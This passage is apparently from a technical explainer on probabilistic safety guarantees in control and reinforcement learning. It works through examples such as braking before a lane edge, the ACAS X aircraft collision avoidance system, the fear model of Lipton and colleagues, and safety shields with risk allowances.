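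#### Estimates that err on the safe side

A designer who cannot compute the safe set exactly may prefer a smaller set that certainly lies inside it. Vinod and Oishi compute such sets for linear systems. If the noise is Gaussian or has a similar shape, and the sets of safe states and available actions are convex, they prove that the probabilistic safe set is also convex, so it contains every state on a straight line between any two of its members. Their algorithm starts at a state inside the set, searches outwards in several directions for the furthest state that still meets the requirement, and includes everything between these points. If the search stops early, the resulting set is smaller but still lies inside the safe set.

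Two simplifications make the search fast without making any state look safer than it is. First, the algorithm fixes all the actions in advance, although an agent that reacts to what happens can be at least as safe. Second, one version of the algorithm uses the sum of the risks at each step as an upper bound on the total risk. If the vehicle at the edge of its lane could drive on after leaving, it would be outside with probability 0.186 after one step and 0.104 after two. The sum is 0.29, so the vehicle stays in the lane for both steps with probability at least 0.71, compared with an exact probability of 0.77. When the vehicle starts from the centre, the same method shows that it stays in its lane for ten steps with probability at least 0.958.

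In a two-dimensional test, the algorithm took about 10 seconds for each required probability, while a grid took 6, although Vinod and Oishi write that their method was faster. Its advantage appears in higher dimensions. On a spacecraft docking problem with four state variables, it took about 9 seconds, while an earlier method that checks each point of a grid took well over two hours. On a 40-dimensional system, which is too large for a grid, it took 12 to 15 minutes, but it searched in only eight directions and the published result is a two-dimensional slice of the set.

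They also compared their algorithm with StocHy, a program that uses a grid but likewise never overstates safety. On a two-dimensional version of the lane example, with ten steps and a required probability of 0.6, StocHy found a larger safe set than their algorithm when the grid spacing was 0.05, but a smaller one when it was 0.15 or more. In three or more dimensions, StocHy understated safety too much to be useful. However, adding up risks becomes less accurate over long horizons. In a 50-step driving problem, their algorithm understated the probability of safety by 0.13 on average.

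A barrier function, B(x), gives another cautious estimate. It is never negative and is at least 1 in the hazard. If its average value rises by at most c per step while the system is safe, the probability of reaching the hazard within N steps is at most B(x) + cN. For the vehicle in its lane, B(x) = x² has c = 0.05, so the hazard probability over ten steps from the centre is at most 0.5. With B(x) = x⁴, c is about 0.023 and the limit falls to 0.23. Both limits are correct, but adding up the risks gave a much lower one, 0.042. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) studies conditions that a system meets exactly when it reaches its target safely with the required probability. Even when a suitable function exists, the designer has to find it.

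### Limits from above and below

The recursion finishes after N rounds when the horizon is N steps, but it can go on forever when the horizon is infinite, so the program needs a stopping rule. Value iteration, the standard method, starts from 0 and usually stops when no value changes by more than a small threshold in a round. Its estimates rise towards V_min, so stopping early underestimates V_min and overstates safety.

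The estimate can change very little between rounds of value iteration and still be far from the true value. Suppose a machine has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of reaching the hazard and the same chance of shutting down safely. Otherwise it keeps running. The two endings are equally likely, so the true hazard probability is 0.5. The first round gives an estimate of one in a million, and the second adds slightly less than that. If the program is set to stop when the estimate changes by less than one in a million, it stops after the second round and reports a hazard probability of about 0.000002.

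Interval iteration avoids this error by computing a second set of values that starts at 1 and falls. In the example, the upper value is still 0.999998 after two rounds, so the two values barely narrow down the true probability. The program stops only when the upper and lower values are close enough, and a designer who needs a guarantee uses the upper one. This can take a long time. For the machine, the gap falls below 0.01 only after about 2.3 million rounds.

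Before computing the upper values, the program must also fix them at 0 in every state where V_min is 0. Otherwise, the state of a vehicle that has stopped for good would keep its starting value of 1. With these values fixed, the upper values in a finite MDP fall to V_min.

For the probability of reaching a target, by contrast, starting from 0 errs on the side of caution. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros prove that the true probability of success is the smallest solution of their recursion, so values that start at 0 stay below it, and a program that stops early understates the chance of success. In the machine example, success means a safe shutdown, and subtracting its estimated probability from 1 gives the upper values of interval iteration.

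### What each version can guarantee

A worst-case guarantee does not depend on how likely the disturbances are or whether they are related to each other. If gusts never exceed 0.2, the vehicle stays in its lane forever, even if an opponent chooses every gust.

A probabilistic guarantee depends on both the distribution of each gust and how gusts are related over time. The probability of at least 0.958 of staying in the lane for ten steps assumes that gusts are independent. If the wind is instead steady, so that the first gust repeats at every step, each gust still has the same distribution, but the probability of leaving the lane within ten steps is 0.32, compared with at most 0.042 for independent gusts. A designer who checked only the distribution of single gusts would miss this difference. Including the wind in the state would correct the model but add another dimension.

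Worst-case analysis treats an extremely unlikely series of disturbances the same as a common one. Suppose the gusts are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.25 and 0.25. The viability kernel is then empty, even though a vehicle that starts at the centre cannot leave the lane in fewer than eight steps, and the chance that it leaves at the eighth is about 5 in 100 billion.

Engineers sometimes combine the two versions by ignoring the rarest disturbances and guarding against all the others. Kariotoglou and colleagues built such a controller for comparison in a seven-step obstacle problem. It ignored the least likely 5 percent of the noise at each step and enlarged the obstacles to allow for the rest. If the noise is independent from step to step, the chance that all seven disturbances stay within the limits is 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent. A plan that is safe within those limits is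 therefore guaranteed only about a 70 percent chance of avoiding the obstacles, although its actual chance may be higher.

This approach underestimates the probability of safety less when the controls are stronger. With the fixed steering rule, a vehicle at the centre of its lane is sure to stay in it for ten steps only if no gust exceeds 0.224. All ten Gaussian gusts stay within that limit with probability 0.02, so the method guarantees only that probability of safety, although the true probability is above 0.95. If the driver could steer up to 0.5 further at each step, the vehicle could withstand gusts of up to 0.7 from anywhere in the lane. All ten gusts stay within this larger limit with probability 0.98, so the method would guarantee at least that probability of safety.

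Some problems contain both kinds of uncertainty. For example, a drone may face random wind and another aircraft whose pilot's decisions have no known probabilities. *A stochastic games framework for verification and control* treats such a problem as a game between a controller and an opponent, with chance also affecting the outcome. The recursion takes the maximum over the controller's actions and the minimum over the opponent's. The result is the highest probability of safely reaching the target that the controller can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

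## Why a safe policy has to act early

The boundary of the probabilistic safe set can lie well before the hazard, so an agent that waits until the hazard is close may already have exceeded its risk tolerance. For the vehicle heading towards the edge, a short formula gives the last position at which it can start braking.

### The last moment to brake

If the brakes always worked, the vehicle could safely wait until it was one step from the edge before stopping, and braking sooner would make it no safer. If each attempt to brake fails with probability q, the lowest possible probability of going over the edge from d steps away is q^d. To stay within a risk tolerance of p, the vehicle has to start braking no later than the smallest distance d for which q^d ≤ p.

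| Chance that braking fails (q) | Last distance for p = 0.05 | For p = 0.01 | For p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 44 | 66 |

If p is 0, no distance is enough. Otherwise, a stricter tolerance adds little to the required distance when the brakes are good. With q = 0.2, a tolerance ten times as strict requires only one or two more steps. Poor brakes add much more distance, so a designer who wants the vehicle to work close to the edge may gain more from improving the brakes than from accepting more risk. At a tolerance of 0.01, reducing q from 0.5 to 0.2 lets the vehicle go four steps closer.

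The formula assumes that braking attempts fail independently. Suppose the brakes are dead on one trip in 200 and work as before on the others. The hazard probability from distance d is then 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.2^d. The vehicle now has to start braking four steps away to meet a tolerance of 0.01. No distance meets a tolerance of 0.001, because starting earlier only adds attempts, and on a trip with dead brakes they all fail.

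### Unavoidable risk and chosen risk

The same reasoning applies to any MDP. The average rise in V_min caused by taking action a in state s is

Δ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_min(s′) − V_min(s).

This is 0 for a safest action and positive for any other. The total hazard probability of a policy that starts in state s₀ is then

V_min(s₀) + E[Σ Δ(s_t, a_t)],

where the sum runs over all the steps of an episode. The first term is the part of the risk that no policy could avoid. The second is the part that this policy's choices add.

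The proof uses the average value of V_min after N steps, which by the definition of Δ equals V_min(s₀) plus the expected rises in those steps. Episodes that have already reached the hazard have a V_min of 1, so they contribute the probability of reaching it within N steps. The other episodes contribute their current V_min, which is at most the policy's probability of reaching the hazard later, so together they contribute at most the probability of first reaching it after step N. This shrinks to 0 as N grows, so the average approaches the total probability of reaching the hazard.

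For the vehicle three steps from the edge, continuing once raises V_min from 0.008 to 0.04, a rise of 0.032. If the vehicle brakes from then on, it adds no more risk, and the total is 0.008 + 0.032 = 0.04, which agrees with 0.2². Continuing a second time adds 0.16 and a third time adds 0.8, each five times the previous rise. A vehicle that never brakes incurs all three rises, and its total is 1.

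Each rise in risk is weighted by the probability that the agent incurs it. Suppose the vehicle brakes at position 3 but, if it slides to position 2, continues from there and brakes again at position 1. It reaches position 2 with probability 0.2, so continuing there adds 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032, and the total is again 0.04.

Two policies can therefore have the same hazard probability for different reasons. A vehicle that starts two steps away and always brakes has a hazard probability of 0.04, all of it unavoidable. A vehicle that starts three steps away and continues once before braking also has a hazard probability of 0.04, but braking immediately would have avoided four fifths of it. An investigator who looked only at the last two steps before an accident would find no difference between the two vehicles. The split between avoidable and unavoidable risk also depends on the starting point. If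 an operator placed the first vehicle two steps from the edge when three would have been enough, the operator could have avoided the extra risk even though the vehicle's policy could not.

No action lowers V_min on average, so later caution can stop adding risk but cannot be expected to reduce the risk the agent has already taken on. At position 2, for example, V_min falls to 0 if the brakes hold and rises to 0.2 if they fail, but the average weighted by probability is still 0.04.

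The same holds if the vehicle has a reverse gear and can try to back away from the edge, because V_min already accounts for every available action. If reversing always worked, V_min would be 0 at every position before the edge, and driving closer would not raise the risk. Risk rises only when the agent gives up a chance of escape that it might not get back.

A designer can treat the risk tolerance as a budget. With a tolerance of 0.05, a vehicle three steps away has 0.05 − 0.008 = 0.042 left. It can continue once without exceeding the tolerance, but not twice. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) call a similar sum along a single observed history the "incurred risk". A later section describes the shields they build on it.

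### Rules that react too late

A simple safety rule blocks any action whose chance of leading straight into the hazard exceeds a set tolerance. For the vehicle, this chance is 0 everywhere except at position 1, so the rule has no effect until the vehicle gets there. By then the hazard probability is at least 0.2, however strict the tolerance. The result is worse with ice on positions 1 and 2, because the rule lets the vehicle drive from position 3 onto the ice, where it can no longer stop.

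Checking further ahead helps only if the check covers enough steps. Suppose the rule checks whether the agent can still keep the hazard probability within the tolerance over the next n steps. With a tolerance of 0.01 and n = 2, the vehicle continues past position 3 because it cannot reach the edge from there in two steps. It then brakes at position 2, where the hazard probability is already 0.04. With n = 3, it brakes at position 3. The value of n must therefore be at least the distance in the timing rule, which can be dozens of steps when the means of escape are unreliable.

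Another common approach is to give the agent a large penalty for entering the hazard and let it learn when to act. In principle, this can make the agent act early. If continuing once from position 3 is worth one point, a penalty of more than about 31 points (1/0.032) is enough to discourage it. But an agent that learns by trial and error does not know the 0.032 in advance and has to discover the danger by having accidents.

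The agent learns about the danger nearest the edge first. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent updates its estimate for an action using the reward it receives and the estimated value of the best action in the next state. When the vehicle first drives over the edge, only the estimate for continuing at position 1 falls. The estimate for driving from position 2 to position 1 does not fall until the brakes have also failed at position 1, because until then braking there still looks safe. The estimate for driving to position 2 takes even longer to fall.

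The agent may then forget what it has learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem in deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to make these estimates. As the agent gets better at avoiding accidents, they become rare in the recent experience used to train the network. The network's estimates for dangerous states drift, and the agent starts causing accidents again. A larger penalty does not prevent this, because the examples that contain the penalty eventually drop out of the training data.

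#### A danger radius around the hazard

Lipton and colleagues' remedy was to penalise the states shortly before an accident as well. Whenever the agent has an accident, their program stores the preceding states in a permanent collection of danger states. The number of steps it goes back is called the "fear radius". Earlier states from the same episode, and states from episodes without accidents, go into a collection of safe states. A second neural network, the fear model F, learns to tell the two apart, and the agent loses λ × F(s′) whenever it moves to a state s′, where λ is a factor the designer chooses.

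The test used a game in which a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it climbs, but falls off if it goes too far. Every move has a random error about as large as the move. The ordinary network soon learned to avoid the fall, but after further training it always moved uphill. With a fear radius of five steps, all the agents stopped falling within 14 runs.

A radius of five steps was too short in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Some agents survived for millions of steps, while others kept having accidents. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves before an accident, too late to prevent it. Lipton and colleagues therefore increased the radius to 20. They also tried showing the ordinary network its past accidents more often, but this did not help. This suggests that more exposure to accidents was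 not enough and that the agent needed an earlier warning.

The video game results were less clear evidence of safety. In Asteroids, agents with a fear model scored higher and lost fewer lives, but in Seaquest they scored higher while losing lives about as often as before. A large enough reward can still outweigh a penalty near the hazard.

A fear radius is also a rough substitute for V_min. It counts only the steps before an accident, but under the timing rule the right distance also depends on how reliable the escape is and how much risk the designer accepts. The fear model's output isn't a true probability either, because half its training examples are danger states however rare accidents are. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, an ideal fear model reduces the average reward by at most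 λε. This loss is small when the best policy stays well away from the hazard. But in the hill game, where λ was 40, if the best policy spent one percent of its time in the danger zone, the average reward could fall by up to 0.4 of a possible 1.

#### "Too late" as a type of failure

Safety engineers have long treated bad timing as a separate type of failure. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, Nancy Leveson's method, lists four ways a control action can be dangerous: the controller omits it; takes it when it should not; takes it too early, too late or out of order; or continues it for too long or not long enough. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to reinforcement learning and applies it to a simulated delivery drone that had learned to fly through a forest. Its timing failures include the case in which the drone starts to avoid an obstacle too late to pass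 it safely.

The drone passed a single tree on every flight in still air, on 95 percent of flights in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, and on 40 percent at 18 metres per second. The researchers blamed the failures mainly on manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong, not on their timing. But the two causes are hard to separate, because a drone that starts to turn earlier can avoid the tree with a gentler turn.

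They concluded that the drone was safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. That limit is lenient, since the drone failed on one flight in 20 at that speed. Even in still air, it sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which they list as a hazard. 20 successes in 20 flights are also weak evidence of safety, because a drone that fails on one flight in ten would succeed on all 20 about 12 percent of the time.

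### Aircraft collision avoidance

Warnings of a collision between aircraft have to come early because pilots need time to respond and the aircraft need time to move apart. Large airliners around the world carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft is about to come too close. TCAS extends the current paths of both aircraft in straight lines and assumes that pilots will respond as instructed after five seconds. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instructions instead of those from TCAS. TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the other crew, but it did not.

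*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a replacement called ACAS X, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory and other organisations developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. ACAS X models an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP with up to ten million states, which describe the aircraft's positions and velocities. The actions are the possible instructions to the pilots, including no instruction. In the model, both aircraft move partly at random, and pilots may respond quickly, slowly or not as expected.

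The designers of ACAS X assign a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to alerting the pilots, strengthening an instruction or reversing it. A computer then works backwards from the moment of a potential collision to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every state. This takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes, which the aircraft carries. The calculation passes the collision penalty back to every earlier state, without the repeated accidents that learning by trial and error would need. The policy therefore acts early, even though the designers never marked out a danger zone.

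The system deals with sensor error separately. Every second, it combines new measurements with its model of aircraft motion to estimate how likely each state is. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) explains that the system represents this estimate as a set of weighted samples, which it uses to look up the best action in the table. The table assumes that the state is known exactly. This keeps the calculation manageable, but the table does not account for the benefit of waiting for a clearer measurement.

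Kochenderfer and colleagues consider a simplified version in which pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. With less than five seconds left, the best policy gives no alert, because an alert would be penalized and could no longer change anything. In this respect, these states resemble dead ends, although the aircraft may still miss each other by luck. When the researchers let pilots respond immediately, the best policy also gave later alerts. The real system allows for a wide range of delays.

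In simulations, ACAS X reduced the risk of collision by 47 percent compared with TCAS and gave 40 percent fewer alerts. Kochenderfer and colleagues also report a 54 percent improvement in safety, but this seems to be the share of the risk under TCAS that remained under ACAS X. With TCAS, the probability of a near collision was 0.0896 times what it would have been without any system, and with ACAS X it was 0.0480 times, a reduction of 46 percent.

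ACAS X did worse when aircraft approached parallel runways, where it gave 38 percent more alerts. The designers had not included these approaches in the model, so a normal landing beside another aircraft could look like the start of a collision. The probabilities in the model determine how early the best policy acts, so if the model is wrong, that policy can act too early or too late.

Holland and colleagues spent 15 months adjusting ACAS X's costs, after which the risk of a near collision was 59 percent lower than with TCAS. They report the reduction in alerts as 59 percent in one place and 50 percent in another. In a head-on encounter between two level aircraft, TCAS gives its first alerts about 26 seconds before they pass. ACAS X's alerts in this case all come later, except for instructions to climb or descend faster. A policy with a better model of the danger can therefore be safer while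 acting later, because it can estimate more accurately how long it can wait.

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared the airliner version, ACAS Xa, with TCAS in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa's safety benefit was 16 to 24 percent greater than that of TCAS when pilots followed their instructions, and about 47 percent greater when one pilot did not. It also gave about 60 percent fewer instructions to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The larger gain when one pilot did not follow instructions, as happened over Überlingen, supports the decision to treat human behaviour as random. However, TCAS was slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

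All these figures come from simulations, and near collisions are too rare for anyone to confirm the figures quickly in service. EUROCONTROL based its simulated encounters mainly on traffic from 2015 and 2016, and recommended monitoring the system in operation for this reason.

### What acting early costs

An early action usually looks unnecessary in hindsight. With a risk tolerance of 0.01, the vehicle has to brake three steps from the edge. In four cases out of five, it could have driven on to the last position and stopped there safely, so it gave up two steps for nothing. A vehicle that always waits until position 2 to brake has a hazard probability of 0.04 on each trip, but about a two-in-three chance of making ten trips without an accident. An agent or designer who judged by ten accident-free trips would wrongly conclude that braking at position 3 has no benefit.

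Earlier warnings also include more false alarms. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80 percent of TCAS alerts in recorded US traffic came during normal operations. About half came from encounters in which pilots were keeping 500 feet of vertical separation by sight, which is allowed. Pilots who get many needless alerts may stop trusting them. Hospitals that use early warnings of sepsis face a similar problem (covered in a later section).

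False alarms can be dangerous. Holland and colleagues distinguish near collisions that the system fails to prevent from those it causes by making an aircraft climb or descend. With TCAS, the second type made up 45 percent of the remaining risk. ACAS X halved the number of near collisions it caused, but they made up 55 percent of its smaller total because it reduced the first type even more.

Suppressing alerts can also be dangerous. TCAS gives no instructions to climb or descend when an aircraft is descending below 900 feet above the ground. Its designers accepted this limit to avoid nuisance alerts near airports. On 29 January 2025, an airliner below that height collided with an army helicopter in Washington. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wagner (2026) reported to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that the airliner's crew had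 received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. A traffic advisory warns pilots of nearby aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre based on it alone.

In a simulation of the accident, ACAS Xa gave the same type of warning eight seconds earlier. It has the same height limit as TCAS, so it would not have told the crew to climb or descend either. When investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in simulation, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 percent. The NTSB also simulated a system that uses the satellite navigation positions broadcast by aircraft, and found that it would have alerted the crew 59 seconds and again 35 seconds before the collision. These results strongly support earlier alerts in that situation. But a lower limit would probably produce more needless alerts on ordinary landings, and the simulated accident does not show how many.

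EUROCONTROL's results include a milder case of the same trade-off. TCAS gave an instruction in 97 percent of very close encounters, and ACAS Xa did so in 85 percent. The missing alerts were all in encounters where the aircraft converged very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no loss of safety from their absence in its simulations.

#### When waiting is better

Sometimes waiting is the safest action, even if there is no penalty for alerting. Suppose another aircraft is at the same height and is equally likely to drift up or down in the next second. If the pilot climbs now, the collision probability is 0.1 if the other aircraft drifts up and 0 if it drifts down, or 0.05 on average. If the pilot waits a second and then moves in the opposite direction to the drift, the collision probability is 0.02 in either case, because there is less time left to move away. Acting early more than doubles the risk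 here because the pilot has to choose a direction before knowing which one is right.

Kochenderfer and colleagues found that the best policy for ACAS X delays some alerts when the two aircraft are at nearly the same height, until it is clearer which will end up above the other. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The delay avoids some alerts altogether and makes the system less likely to have to reverse its first instruction. The penalty for reversals still needed careful adjustment, because the first version that Holland and colleagues tested reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. They raised the penalty for a first reversal and ruled out a second.

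The hazard may also go away by itself. Suppose the braking vehicle is approaching a closed gate instead of an edge. At each step, including the one on which the vehicle arrives, the gate has a 0.5 chance of opening, and once open it stays open. The vehicle hits the gate only if the brakes keep failing and the gate stays closed, so V_min(d) is (0.2 × 0.5)^d = 0.1^d. With a tolerance of 0.01, the vehicle can now wait to brake until it is two steps away instead of three.

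If the vehicle brakes at position 3, its hazard probability is 0.001, but it will probably stop permanently in front of a gate that was about to open. If it continues once and brakes only if the gate is still closed, the hazard probability is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Waiting adds 0.004 to this probability, compared with 0.032 when the hazard was an edge, and half the time the vehicle does not have to brake.

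## Shields that limit the probability of reaching a hazard

A designer who has calculated V_min knows when the vehicle must brake, but a learning agent chooses its own actions, many of them at random early in training. The designer can use this knowledge to build a shield, which blocks unsafe actions while the agent learns with almost any algorithm. But deciding which actions to block is hard when outcomes depend on chance.

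### The classical shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. It treats safety as a game in which the agent chooses the actions and an opponent chooses among the outcomes the model allows. A state is winning if the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome is a winning state.

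One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because another six litres could flow in before the valve can close.

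A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before each choice, or it can check the agent's choice afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. Checking afterwards also works for an agent that has finished learning. If the agent is still learning, the designer has to decide what it should learn from a replaced action. The agent can receive a penalty for the action it proposed, or it can credit that action with the replacement's reward. Either way, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

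Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield prevents every violation and interferes as little as possible. The shield blocks an action only if taking it would leave the agent unable to rule out a violation in some environment that fits the model.

Like the shields for hidden states, the classical shield is far too strict for many environments with random outcomes. It would reject every action available to the moving vehicle. Heck and colleagues extend the shield to such cases by allowing only the safest actions, but the vehicle then has to brake immediately, even a hundred steps from the edge.

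They also tested this shield on an agent that crosses a slippery corridor with a pit and optimizes only for reward. Without a shield, the agent fell into the pit 12.5 percent of the time. The shield reduced this to zero but allowed only 2 percent of the agent's choices.

### Limiting the risk of each action

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a more lenient rule. They define the risk of an action as the hazard probability if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. Their shield allows an action if

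δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything.

The limit is relative because in some states every action is dangerous. A fixed limit could block every action in those states, while a relative limit always allows the safest one.

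A weakness of this rule is that no value of δ lets the braking vehicle approach the edge and then makes it stop. Continuing is five times as risky as braking at every position (0.04 against 0.008 three steps from the edge, and 1 against 0.2 at the last position). If δ is above 0.2, the shield makes the vehicle brake immediately, however far it is from the edge. If δ is 0.2 or lower, the shield lets it drive over the edge. The rule also allows only actions with zero risk in states where V_min is 0, because any multiple of 0 is still 0.

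Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They learned from observation how the ghosts move, then computed each action's risk over the next ten steps. The table shows the share of games won during 300 training episodes.

| Maze size | Ghosts | Won without a shield | Won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
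| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep them from surrounding the player. Even so, the average score in the largest maze rose from −129 to 340, because the shield often kept the player safe for a while. In a second test, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without hitting other forklifts. Shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the forklift's success rate from 16 to 71 percent.

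These results show that the shield makes accidents rarer, but it does not limit their total probability. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still make a violation highly likely, because the shield evaluates each action as if the agent will be careful afterwards. They also loosen the shield whenever the agent stops making progress, which weakens the protection.

#### How acceptable risks add up

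Heck and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-step task. At each of the first two steps, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that leads to the hazard with probability 0.1. At the third, it has no choice and faces a 0.1 probability of the hazard.

The minimum hazard probability is 0.1. Taking one optional risk raises the probability to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. This is less than twice the minimum, so a relative shield with δ = 0.5 allows the risky action at both steps. An agent that takes both risks reaches the hazard with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

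A fixed limit on the risk of each action has the same flaw. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that adds shields to standard reinforcement learning software. Its shields block any action whose risk exceeds a threshold. If every action exceeds it, they allow only the least risky ones. In the three-step task, a threshold of 0.2 allows both optional risks because each has a risk of 0.19, and the agent can again reach the hazard with probability 0.271. With ten optional risks instead of two, this probability would be 0.69, although no action would have a risk above 0.19.

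Pranger and Könighofer describe their shields as providing formal safety guarantees. The threshold limits the probability of reaching a hazard if the agent takes an action and then behaves as safely as possible. An agent that seeks reward will often behave differently, so the threshold does not limit its total hazard probability, though a designer could easily read the guarantee that way.

In some environments, a fixed threshold is enough. With a threshold of 0.05, the vehicle can drive to position 2 but then has to brake until it stops or goes over the edge. Its total hazard probability is 0.04.

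Jansen and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which evaluates each action as if the agent will make the worst possible choices afterwards. If an action passes this test, the probability of reaching a hazard stays within the limit whatever the agent does next. However, in some states no action may pass, and the shield may be too restrictive to be useful.

### Dividing a risk allowance

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by tracking how much risk the agent may still take. The designer first computes V_min, or a slightly higher upper limit, for every state, using methods such as interval iteration. Each state also includes an allowance q, the highest hazard probability the agent may still incur from there. The allowance starts at the risk tolerance p.

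At every step, the agent chooses an action a and also assigns an allowance q′(s′) to each state s′ that might come next. Its choice has to meet two conditions:

q′(s′) ≥ V_min(s′) for every possible next state, and

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × q′(s′) ≤ q.

The first condition ensures that the agent can keep within its new allowance whichever state it reaches. The second ensures that the new allowances do not exceed the old one on average. The agent then reaches one of the possible next states at random and continues with the allowance it assigned to that state.

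Suppose the vehicle starts three steps from the edge with an allowance of 0.05. If it continues, the only possible next state is position 2, so it arrives there with an allowance of at most 0.05. This is enough because V_min(2) is 0.04. It cannot simply continue again, because position 1 requires an allowance of at least 0.2.

If the agent brakes at position 2, it stops with probability 0.8 and then needs no allowance. It can therefore assign its whole allowance of 0.05 to the case where it slides, which gives it 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 at position 1. This is enough to brake there, which requires 0.2. An allowance can rise after a bad outcome because the agent needed none of it for the good outcome.

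The agent can use up the spare allowance by choosing at random. At position 2, it can continue with probability 1/16 and brake otherwise. It then reaches position 1 with probability 1/16 + 15/16 × 0.2 = 0.25 and goes over the edge from there with probability 0.2, so its total probability of going over the edge is exactly 0.05. In the software, the agent names a preferred action and a second choice. If the preferred action needs more than the available allowance but the second does not, the program chooses between them at random, giving the preferred action the highest probability the allowance permits.

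The allowance also takes the place of memory. The gambling agent in the first section had a tolerance of 0.04 and could gamble at most fifteen times, so its policy had to count its gambles. An allowance makes counting unnecessary because it shrinks after each gamble that changes nothing. After fifteen such gambles, only 0.0014 is left, and another would require at least 0.005.

#### The two guarantees

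Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on the state and the allowance reaches the hazard with probability at most p. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. From any state outside the hazard, the probability of reaching it within zero steps is 0, which doesn't exceed any allowance. If the probability of reaching the hazard within n steps never exceeds the allowance, then the probability of reaching it within n + 1 steps is at most the average of the next allowances, which is at most q by the second condition.

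Because the result covers every such policy, it covers the bad ones that an agent follows early in training. But the limit applies to each episode separately. With a tolerance of 0.01, ten accidents in a thousand training episodes would be consistent with the guarantee.

A second theorem shows that if the designer knows V_min exactly, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best of all safe policies, including those with memory. If the designer knows only an upper bound on V_min, the reward approaches this optimum as the bound gets closer to V_min. This convergence requires some policy with a hazard probability strictly below p, because if p equaled V_min at the start, even the slightest overestimate would exceed the initial allowance.

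#### Tests

In the following tests, the researchers combined their shield with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. On the grids, each move has the probability shown of going in a random direction other than the one chosen.

| Test | States | Probability of a wrong direction | Risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | none | 0.001 |
| Colour bomb, small grid | 81 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
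| Colour bomb, large grid | 900 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Pac-Man with one ghost | over 100,000 | none | 0.01 |

In media streaming, the randomness comes from data packets arriving and leaving, and the agent must not use the fast connection more than 20 times in 40 steps. In Pac-Man, the ghost is the only danger.

The shielded agents met the safety requirement throughout training in every test and came close to the highest possible reward on all the grids. They learned somewhat more slowly than agents without a shield, and much more slowly at the bridge. The direct route to the goal there is too risky, because any move from a square next to lava has at least a 1.3 percent chance of slipping into it, more than the entire tolerance. The unshielded agent learned that route almost immediately, while the shielded one had to find a way over the bridge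 or around the lava.

The researchers also compared their method with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, which both limit expected cost. PPO-Lagrangian does this by adjusting the weight λ on cost. Both methods seemed to learn the constraint, but neither achieved a good reward in all the tests. When the researchers relaxed the tolerance to 0.5 and allowed up to a million steps, both methods still failed at the bridges and on the large colour bomb grid. CPO found the best policy on the small grid, but much more slowly than the shielded agent.

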